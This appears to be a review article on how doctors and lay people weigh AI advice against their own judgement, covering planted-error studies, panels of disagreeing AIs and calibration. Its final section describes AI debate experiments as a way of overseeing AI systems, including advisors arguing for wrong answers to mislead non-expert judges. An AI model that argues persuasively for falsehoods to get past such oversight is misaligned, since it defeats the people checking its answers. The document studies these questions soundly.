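The same paper describes a bakery that gave its staff AI forecasts of the next day's sales. The staff's own forecasts became more accurate and the bakery threw less away, but it also sold less. Whether the staff had improved depends on how the owner weighs waste against lost sales, which forecast accuracy doesn't measure.

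## Does professional experience help people reject wrong AI advice?

A professional who consults a single AI system may also have to choose between conflicting answers, the AI's and their own. If choosing well takes knowledge of the subject, experienced professionals should follow wrong advice less often than novices do and accept right advice at least as often. Both conditions matter, because a doctor who rejected all advice would meet the first while also rejecting advice that was right.

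Researchers can measure accepting correct AI advice and rejecting wrong advice separately if people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. The adoption rate is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. The resistance rate is how often people keep the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone who always ignores the AI has an adoption rate of 0 percent and a resistance rate of 100 percent, and someone who always follows it has the reverse.

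### Planted errors in medical images

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had produced them. For each participant, two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Among the radiologists, 28 percent diagnosed both of those cases correctly and 28 percent got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17 percent diagnosed both correctly and 42 percent got both wrong.

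Radiologists diagnosed about 50 percent of cases correctly when the advice was wrong, and the other physicians 38 percent. When the advice was right, the figures were about 90 and 75 percent. The radiologists' lead was therefore similar in both situations, as one would expect if they simply knew more about X-rays. Radiologists also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were no different.

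Two wrong suggestions per person are too few to identify who is good at resisting them. If every radiologist had a 50 percent chance of getting each of these cases right, about 25 percent would get both right by luck and about 25 percent would get both wrong, which is close to what happened.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a clearer benefit of experience. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Very experienced readers were therefore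 more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong, and no less accurate when it was right, which supports both halves of the prediction. But they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without an AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable without the AI but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable with or without it. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings. False alarms also test only the first half of the prediction.

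### Experts who ignore good advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 people recruited online to estimate a man's weight and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. After their first estimates, everyone received the same advice, which the researchers said came from either an algorithm or other people. The professionals gave the advice less weight than the online participants did, whichever source was named. When the advice was attributed to an algorithm, the online participants ended up more accurate than the professionals.

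This comparison rests on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice gave a 12 percent chance to something that then happened, so ignoring it would have helped. But the tendency to discount advice has also appeared outside security work. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which experienced lawyers gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating a verdict.

Doctors sometimes do the same with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues had 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, examine videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can develop into cancer. The percentages here are calculated from the study's published counts. Experts kept a right answer despite wrong AI advice in 13 of 18 cases (72 percent), and non-experts in 37 of 52 (71 percent). When the AI was right and they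 had been wrong, experts switched in 16 of 57 cases (28 percent) and non-experts in 70 of 183 (38 percent).

The experts were therefore no better at resisting wrong advice and may have been worse at adopting correct advice, though a ten-point gap could be due to chance in groups this small. Before seeing the AI's advice, they were only slightly more accurate than the others, at 71 percent compared with 68, but consistently more confident. In interviews, endoscopists often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

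Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, compared three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents. Each diagnosed 100 ear images without help and then, three months later, with an AI that was right about the main diagnosis on 95 of them. Without help, the professors were right 79 percent of the time, the senior residents 65 percent and the junior residents 54 percent. With the AI, the senior residents were right more often than the professors, at 94 percent compared with 90, and the junior residents were right 87 percent of the time.

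The professors were still the best at catching the AI's mistakes. They gave the right diagnosis in 11 of their 15 readings of the five images that the AI got wrong. But when the AI was right and disagreed with their first diagnosis, they switched to its answer only about 77 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for senior residents and 83 percent for juniors. The AI was right so often that the professors lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

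The table compares final accuracy, in percent, in the four studies that report results with both right and wrong advice. Most of the figures are calculated from the published results, and a few are ranges because the published counts are not enough to determine the exact value.

| Study | Group | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists | 90 | 50 |
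| | Other physicians | 75 | 38 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82 | 46 |
| | Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| | Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Roser and colleagues | Experts | 81 | 33 |
| | Non-experts | 81 | 37 |
| Yi and colleagues | Professors | 91 | 73 |
| | Senior residents | 95–96 | 56–68 |
| | Junior residents | 89 | 32–40 |

If the cases were equally hard, someone who never looked at the advice would score about the same in both columns, so the gap between the columns roughly measures how strongly the advice influenced each group. Experience narrowed this gap for mammograms and ear images but not for chest X-rays or Barrett's oesophagus.

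### Language models as advisors

Language models can give reasons and cite sources, which gives an expert more to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. In their experiment it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that is no longer among the strongest. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology took part. All but three had finished specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after it. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, read CORA's answer, judged whether the passages supported it, and answered again.

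The physicians' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. Their adoption rate was 64 percent and their resistance rate 65 percent, so they neither followed CORA blindly nor ignored its advice. But they would have done better by always siding with CORA. In 219 cases, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The physicians chose correctly in 141 of these, a selection accuracy of 64 percent, while that rule would have chosen correctly in 171, or 78 percent. Over all 736 answers, it would have been right 87.5 percent of the time.

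Physicians were more likely to follow CORA's advice, right or wrong, when they thought its citations supported it. They adopted right advice 77 percent of the time when they thought at least one passage supported it, compared with 34 percent when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, those who saw no support kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who saw support kept it in only 8 of 23. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and specialists often missed the difference. However, the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have called a passage supportive because they already accepted the answer.

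Training in AI did not prevent planted errors from misleading doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In this 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of those cases. These physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76 percent of all cases, compared with 91 percent for physicians with error-free recommendations. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 62 percent. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

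Other studies measure who gains most from language models. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, non-specialists' rate of correct treatment decisions for stroke patients rose from 60 to 85 percent with a model's help, while expert specialists showed no statistically significant gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians' accuracy differed across four levels of experience before they saw a model's suggestions, but not significantly afterwards. The study used only five cases, so it could easily have missed smaller differences. These results suggest that a good advisor can partly replace subject knowledge, but they don't show who would notice when the advisor is wrong.

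Using AI does not always make junior clinicians as accurate as senior ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians using AI were still less accurate than senior clinicians using it, after allowing for the type of scan.

Failing to adopt right advice can be as much of a problem as accepting wrong advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it with AI assistance in only 35 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the physician. This may help explain why doctors using AI often do not clearly outperform the AI alone in randomised trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial with this result, in which doctors still did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether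 they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

### When an AI contradicts a colleague

Few studies have tested how professionals choose between two AI systems that contradict each other. The nearest equivalent is breast screening in Britain, where two people read each mammogram and arbitrators decide if the readers disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centres also review cases in which both readers want a recall.

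In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from about 45,600 women and replaced the second reader with an AI from Google. Pairs of readers from a group of 22 experienced readers then arbitrated. The researchers knew which women had cancer at screening or were diagnosed within the next 39 months. The table shows the percentage of women recalled before arbitration, counting a recall by either the human reader or the AI, and the percentage recalled after it.

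| Women | Recalled before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| Cancer found from symptoms before the next screening | 32.4 | 8.8 |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 34.0 | 8.1 |
| No cancer | 11.8 | 3.2 |

Arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women an unnecessary recall, but it also rejected recall for about 120 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. The arbitrators were very good at rejecting false alarms but much worse at keeping early warnings. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how one weighs missed cancers against needless tests.

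Some of the rejections were reasonable. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had recommended recalling, and the researchers knew the exact location of the cancer for 84 of them. In 36 of those cases, the AI had marked the wrong place, so its correct recommendation was based on wrong evidence. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. All the arbitrators were trained readers, so the study cannot show whether less experienced people would have done worse.

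The instructions given to arbitrators may matter as much as their experience. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers reviewed cases the AI had flagged but the human readers had cleared. The researchers told them to recall women even for subtle signs of cancer, which should make them accept more of the AI's warnings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader knows whether the first was an AI or a radiologist, so the researchers can look for bias towards either source, which could help explain such decisions.

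The results of these studies may not apply to a choice between two AI systems, because two such systems are more likely to both be wrong on a question than a doctor and a model are.

### Why the findings differ

One reason is how accurate the AI is compared with the person. In the mammogram experiment, 30 percent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, so participants could gain a lot by being sceptical. The AI in the ear study was wrong on only 5 percent of images. If the accuracies in the table had stayed the same, the professors would have been more accurate overall than the senior residents only if the AI had been wrong on at least about a quarter of images. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make experience look more valuable than it would be with an advisor that is rarely wrong.

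Doctors in other fields may also do worse when they overrule a stronger AI. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics.

Whether experience helps also depends on whether an expert could have spotted the error. The false alarms in the aneurysm study included harmless variations in artery shape, which an experienced reader can learn to recognise. Other errors are hard for even experts to spot. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on which the AI performed worse than usual. Without advice, clinicians chose the best treatment in only 47 percent of 225 decisions, so experience probably helps least on the cases where this AI was weakest.

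Finally, studies define experience differently. The endoscopy experts' small lead over non-experts suggests that years in a job are a poor proxy for tested ability. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured both experience and ability. Their 140 radiologists estimated the probability of various findings in chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging nor previous use of AI tools predicted how much a radiologist gained from the AI. Unaided accuracy did not reliably predict the gain either, but radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were generally also more accurate with it.

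The AI's accuracy mattered far more. Radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 percentage points when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, but rose by 17 points when the estimate was off by more than 80.

These results are compatible with the benefit of experience in the mammogram study, because a person's overall gain depends on both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. A radiologist who rejects most advice, good and bad, could gain as much as one who accepts most of it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* similarly found no correlation between the experience of 86 intensive-care doctors and their AI-supported choices of drug doses. This result has the same limitation, because a doctor can move towards an AI's suggestion whether or not it is good.

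Yu and colleagues also found that a statistical effect can make weak professionals seem to benefit most from AI. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without the AI will look weak, and will probably do better on a second attempt even if the AI doesn't help. When the researchers used the same cases to measure ability and improvement, they found a strong but false link between the two, which disappeared when they used separate cases. They concluded that, without a reliable way to predict who benefits, hospitals may need to directly measure each radiologist's results with the AI.

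## Is skill with AI advisors separate from skill at the task?

If neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts how much a radiologist gains from AI, some other ability might. Some researchers have looked for it by giving ordinary people advice from several AIs and recording which advice they follow. Others have measured how well people work alone and with an AI, to see whether those who do best alone also do best with the AI.

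### What people do with several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each 50 cases from one of three tasks. In the income task, participants predicted whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the dating task, they predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again.

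In the main study, 260 of these people received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a small program that was right on 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction. Before reading the advice, participants were right 64 percent of the time.

Participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7 percent with three AIs and 70.6 percent with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68 percent with three and 64 percent with one. The number of AIs made no clear difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not clearly better than one on any task. Even with three AIs, the typical participant in the dating task would have done slightly better by copying any one of them.

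A panel of five AIs should have been more useful than a smaller one. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent. The AIs had all learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably shared errors, and voting probably improved their accuracy by less than this. But participants also responded oddly to some kinds of disagreement. The table shows adoption and resistance rates in percent, counting the panel's majority as the AI's answer.

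| Advice | Adoption: income | Adoption: reoffending | Adoption: dating | Resistance: income | Resistance: reoffending | Resistance: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 59 | 36 | 42 | 49 | 73 | 56 |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 90 | 54 | 59 | 21 | 42 | 32 |
| Three AIs, split 2–1 | 46 | 31 | 37 | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 99 | 68 | 63 | 20 | 58 | 44 |
| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 80 | 35 | 43 | 51 | 50 | 62 |
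| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 31 | 22 | 24 | 68 | 84 | 67 |

People followed unanimous panels far more often than divided ones, which is reasonable up to a point because a unanimous panel is more likely to be right. But they also relied too much on unanimous panels that were wrong. In the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it only about 20 percent of the time when a unanimous panel disagreed, compared with 49 percent when a single AI disagreed. One participant in the dating task wrote about a panel's majority, "I felt I had to go along".

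A single dissenter among five AIs weakened this pressure. When predicting reoffending, people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67 percent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 38 percent when one AI dissented. But they also became less willing to adopt right answers, and their accuracy in these cases fell from 67 to 37 percent. Accuracy may have fallen partly because majorities with a dissenter are wrong more often.

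People seem to have made too little use of 3–2 majorities. If each AI is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the three are right are

(0.7/0.3)³ × (0.3/0.7)² = 0.7/0.3,

which are the same as the odds that a single AI is right. The two dissenters cancel two of the three. Yet people adopted a right answer from a 3–2 majority only 22 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 59 percent for a single AI. Their accuracy did not clearly improve in any task when the panel split this way, although it did when the split was 4–1.

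The same table shows roughly how well people told right advice from wrong. If someone switched to the majority's answer at a fixed rate, whether or not it was right, their adoption and resistance rates would add up to 100. The pairs in the table add up to 105 on average. How often participants followed the panel depended on how united it was, but at a given level of agreement they were barely more likely to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong. These are group averages, so some individuals may have been much better.

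In a further study, the remaining 88 participants received advice from three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. The participants were about as accurate as with plain AIs and relied on the advice about as much.

### Second opinions and opposing arguments

Adding a second opinion can make people more sceptical of an AI's advice without making them more accurate. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether film reviews were positive or negative. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. They followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not clearly change. Telling participants that the second opinion came from a person rather than another AI made no difference.

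Lu and colleagues think a likely reason is that the second opinion often disagreed when the AI was right. If the AI is the better advisor, it will be right in most disputes, so a person who treats every disagreement as a warning will reject a lot of good advice.

A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice without relying less on right advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may differ from those who don't, although the researchers compared them with similar participants who had no second opinion.

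Agreement can mislead people even when it carries no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some saw only the model's overall recommendation, while others also saw its conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the two separate conclusions agreed.

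When the separate assessments agreed, showing them made people accept correct recommendations more often (80 percent of the time instead of 71) and reject wrong ones less often (25 percent instead of 37.5). When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model. Only eight cars in each group had wrong recommendations, so the figures for wrong advice depend on few examples.

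In every version of this experiment, participants would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice. They were right 62 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI. They rejected its advice in 30.5 percent of cases, and the advice was wrong in about a third of those. If they had rejected advice at random, it would have been wrong in only a quarter of those cases, so they had some ability to spot errors, but too little to justify rejecting advice so often.

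Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about car expertise were more likely to reject wrong recommendations, as the domain-expertise view predicts. Mishra and colleagues do not report whether these participants also rejected more correct recommendations, which would cancel some of the benefit.

Another approach is to show people the arguments on both sides. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) proposed adding an argument against an AI's prediction to reduce over-reliance on it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested a similar idea on science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. They chose participants who had studied the subjects at school but probably could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong.

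People who saw arguments for and against an answer judged it correctly 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.8 percent for those who saw the answer alone. People who saw the AI's full reasoning also scored 60.4 percent, but mostly because it made them accept more answers. The published figures imply that people with two-sided arguments rejected 53 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 45 percent for those with the full reasoning. Each group had only 25 people and made about 200 judgements, so chance alone could produce the gap between 60.4 and 53.8 percent.

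### Separate scores for working alone and with an AI

These experiments show how people perform on average, but a separate skill would appear as lasting differences between people. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann looked for such differences among 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are old, and Llama by itself was right only 39 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for people working alone.

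The researchers used a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds of a right answer alone = solo ability − difficulty

log-odds of a right answer with AI = ability with AI − difficulty.

Solo ability and question difficulty are on a log-odds scale, so someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it alone, and someone one unit above it has a 73 percent chance. Because the model accounts for difficulty, getting easier questions does not make a person look more able.

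They compared this model with a simpler one that gives each person a single ability for both situations. The two-ability model was better at predicting answers that had been left out when estimating the abilities, by 50.9 units of log-probability with a standard error of 10.2. Spread over thousands of answers, this is a small improvement per answer, but it is very unlikely to be luck.

A better fit for a model with two abilities would not by itself establish a separate skill. Working with AI reduced the variance of people's scores by 59 percent, which may make a model with one ability fit badly. The correlation between the two abilities is more informative, because a correlation near 1 would mean that the same people are best with and without AI.

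Riedl and Weidmann estimate a correlation of 0.34 between ability alone and ability with AI, but most participants answered only three questions alone. Among those who answered six, which gives a more precise measure of solo ability, the correlation was 0.64. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the better of two candidates working alone would also be the better one with AI 61 percent of the time at the lower correlation and 72 percent at the higher one, compared with 50 percent by chance. Subject ability is therefore a useful but far from perfect guide to performance with an AI.

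The researchers then looked for a trait that might explain the difference. They had language models rate each person's messages for signs of perspective-taking, such as considering what the AI knew and giving it missing information. People with higher ratings did better with the AI. The ratings had no statistically clear link to people's accuracy when they worked alone, though the estimate was positive and too uncertain to rule out a link. Perspective-taking was also the best predictor of success with AI in Ming's small forecasting study.

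Each person's ratings also varied from question to question, and the AI gave better responses on questions where the person showed more perspective-taking than usual. General familiarity with AI would not explain this. But the ratings come from the same messages that produced the responses, so clear writing could have raised both the ratings and the quality of the responses. The researchers controlled for the messages' length and readability, but they did not vary perspective-taking themselves, so they cannot tell whether it caused the better responses.

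The estimated benefit from AI also fell as the researchers revised their work. In an earlier version, summarised on the project's website, the average gain was 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. In the November 2026 version, it was 24 and 16. Both versions include the claim that the two abilities differ.

### Knowing how good one is

Good calibration should also help people use advice well. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs of faces and give the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

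Ability was the share of photographs a person classified correctly without help. Calibration was

−|average confidence − share correct|,

so the best possible score is 0. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time and is 76 percent confident on average scores −11 percentage points. Participants' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about that much, and nearly 80 percent of them were overconfident.

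The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 percent. The gain was 2.2 points smaller for people whose ability was one standard deviation higher, and 1.4 points larger for people whose calibration was one standard deviation better. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

Gains can be misleading because less able people have more room to improve, and an organisation choosing an arbiter cares about final accuracy. In the same estimates, a one standard deviation increase in ability went with about 1.8 points more accuracy with the AI, and the same increase in calibration with about 1.5 points more. Without the AI, the difference for calibration was only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Calibration therefore helped people use advice without making them better at the task, as one would expect of a separate skill.

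Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, because they overruled it, and underconfident people lost more when it was wrong, because they followed it. The gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would fall to 2.3 points if everyone using AI were also perfectly calibrated.

Even so, 68 percent of the people with AI help did worse than they would have by copying the AI's estimates. The AI was more accurate than about 94 percent of people working alone, so most people had little reason to overrule it.

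Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, a larger sample from the data Yu and colleagues had used. Among radiologists of similar ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points from AI. The effect is small, but the average radiologist gained only 0.52 points, because radiologists were already right on about 90 percent of assessments.

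This support is encouraging but weak, because Martin co-wrote the original study and the link was not clear in every analysis. It could easily have been due to chance in a subset of 140 radiologists, and also when Martin measured calibration separately at different levels of confidence. The separate measurement is arguably closer to what an arbiter needs, because someone who is too sure on hard cases and too unsure on easy ones can look perfectly calibrated on average but will overrule an advisor on the wrong cases.

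### From one AI to several

Both lines of research use a single AI, and success with one AI may depend on abilities that matter less when choosing between several. Much of the skill that Riedl and Weidmann measured involves conversation. A person can give the model missing information, question a step or ask it to try again, which can lead to an answer that neither would have reached alone.

Their data contain some evidence of this. On questions that the person and the AI would probably each have got wrong alone, people who were very good at working with AI were right about 7 percentage points more often than someone who always picked the better of the two separate answers would have been. An arbiter who must pick between finished reports cannot gain in this way, but some of the conversational skill may carry over if the arbiter can question the advisors.

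Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment that is closer to arbitration. Its 1,621 participants classified the sentiment of reviews or answered logical reasoning questions, and those with AI help received a fixed recommendation and explanation, without any conversation. They achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain they would have made by always picking the better of their own answer and the AI's. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

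In this experiment, people varied almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their general judgement. Deference can look like skill if the AI is accurate enough. Suppose one person always follows the AI, and another ignores it and is right 75 percent of the time. The follower does better than the other person if the AI is right 90 percent of the time, but worse if it is right 60 percent of the time, even though neither has changed how they decide.

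The older experiment provides the data closest to choosing between answers, but it could not test whether ability alone and ability with advice are separate, because different people worked alone and with advice. The strongest evidence that the two abilities are separate therefore comes from conversations with one AI.

Calibration should carry over better, but it also changes when there are several advisors. In the experiment with photographs, the arbiter had to compare their own judgement with the AI's. Someone with no opinion about a legal question instead has to judge which of two advisors is more reliable on it, and they can't work that out from knowing the limits of their own legal knowledge. Knowing those limits might at least lead them to use a combination rule or ask a lawyer.

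### What a direct test needs

A test of arbitration skill should give everyone the same questions and the same conflicting answers, without letting them continue the conversation. Otherwise, some people will score higher because they received clearer advice or wrote better prompts. The panel experiment did not meet this condition for comparing individuals. Tsuchiya and Baba drew a random set of AIs for each participant, so two people judging the same defendant could face different disagreements.

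The test also has to separate the person's contribution from the advisors'. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a candidate who pastes a task into an AI and returns its reply may score as well as a skilled user. With several advisors, an unskilled person could likewise score well by following the best one. One remedy is to select disputes so that each advisor is right in half of them, and to mix up the order, length and tone of the answers. Anyone who always sides with the same model, or with the longer answer, will then score about 50 percent.

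A test built only this way would not measure how well people use track records, because no advisor in it has a better record than another. Another set of disputes could use advisors of unequal quality and show participants each advisor's past results. Participants would then need to beat the score from always following the better advisor, or from a fixed rule that uses the advisors' records by topic.

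Researchers should measure participants' subject ability before showing them any advice, by having them answer the disputed questions or equally hard ones on the same subject. In some studies of AI advice, people never give an unaided answer. For these studies, *Beyond AI advice* compares people who received advice with a control group on the same case. This comparison can show how often advice changes answers on average, but not whether a particular person chose better than their own knowledge would predict.

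Each person also needs to judge many disputes. Suppose people's true selection accuracy averages 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points between people. On n disputes, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences is

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.7 × 0.3/n).

With 16 disputes, the share is 16 percent, so the ranking mostly reflects luck. The share rises to 70 percent with 200 disputes. Arbitration skill is even harder to measure than selection accuracy because it is the difference between two scores, and luck affects both.

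The test would then have to cover several subjects, such as tax, medicine and programming. If judging advisors is a general skill, people who choose between tax advisors better than their knowledge of tax predicts should also do the same in medicine, relative to their medical knowledge. If there is no such link, an organisation would need a separate arbiter for each subject, even if some people are very good at judging advice on tax.

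*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of existing measures of skill with generative AI, recommends a similar comparison, testing whether a statistical model with several distinct abilities fits people's scores better than one with a single "AI competence" factor. It also recommends testing whether the abilities transfer, and having people think aloud while they answer trial questions, to check that the questions test the intended decision and not obscure subject knowledge. For arbitration, thinking aloud would help show whether someone chose an answer because they noticed a contradiction or because they already knew the rule.

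The forecasting and chess studies met only some of these conditions. In the forecasting experiment by Petropoulos and colleagues, everyone faced the same choices but had little opportunity to use subject knowledge. The chess results don't include a record of the engines' disagreements.

Finally, the same participants should take a second version of the test months later, with new questions. Half the disputes could come from the original models and half from models the participants have not used. If participants keep their ranking with the old models but not with the new ones, the test has mostly measured familiarity with particular advisors, and an organisation would have to retest people whenever it changed models.

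## Can non-experts find the right answer by hearing AIs argue?

Experiments on AI debate meet several of the conditions for a direct test of arbitration. Two advisors defend opposite answers, the experimenters know which is right, and the arbiter, called the judge, starts with little knowledge of the subject. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. They reasoned that if refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, the debater with the true answer should usually win, even when the judge could not have found that answer alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

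### How a debate works

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The stories were around 28,000 characters long, and because they were invented, general knowledge was almost no help. In 91 percent of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent.

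1. The judge reads a question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and gives each a probability.
2. Each debater defends one of the answers in an opening statement, without seeing the other's statement.
3. The judge asks questions or comments, and updates the probabilities.
4. The debaters reply in turn, using up to 750 characters each. Up to 250 of these can be quotations from the story, and the software highlights exact quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine.
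5. The judge either pays a small penalty for another round or ends the debate, and the latest probabilities become the verdict.

The judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Someone who stops immediately at 50 percent scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who puts 90 percent on the right answer scores −0.25, and one who puts 90 percent on the wrong answer scores −3.42. Judges therefore do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

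For comparison, some sessions had a single advisor, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, so a judge who always believed the advisor would be right 50 percent of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in a similar position. But most chatbots are right more than half the time, so these sessions make relying on one advisor look worse than it usually is.

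### Judging a story one has not read

In the main experiment by Michael and colleagues, the advisors were people, mostly from New York University's debating team. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of sessions with a single advisor. In debates, their accuracy was within about nine percentage points of the estimated ceiling for someone who had read the story, although the debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of the text on average.

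With GPT-4 as the advisor, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent after hearing a single advisor. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it defended one alone, judges were still right 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when a person did so. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, which describes pilot debates about computer code before judges who could not program, explains that testing whether debate protects non-experts requires a single advisor that can often fool them.

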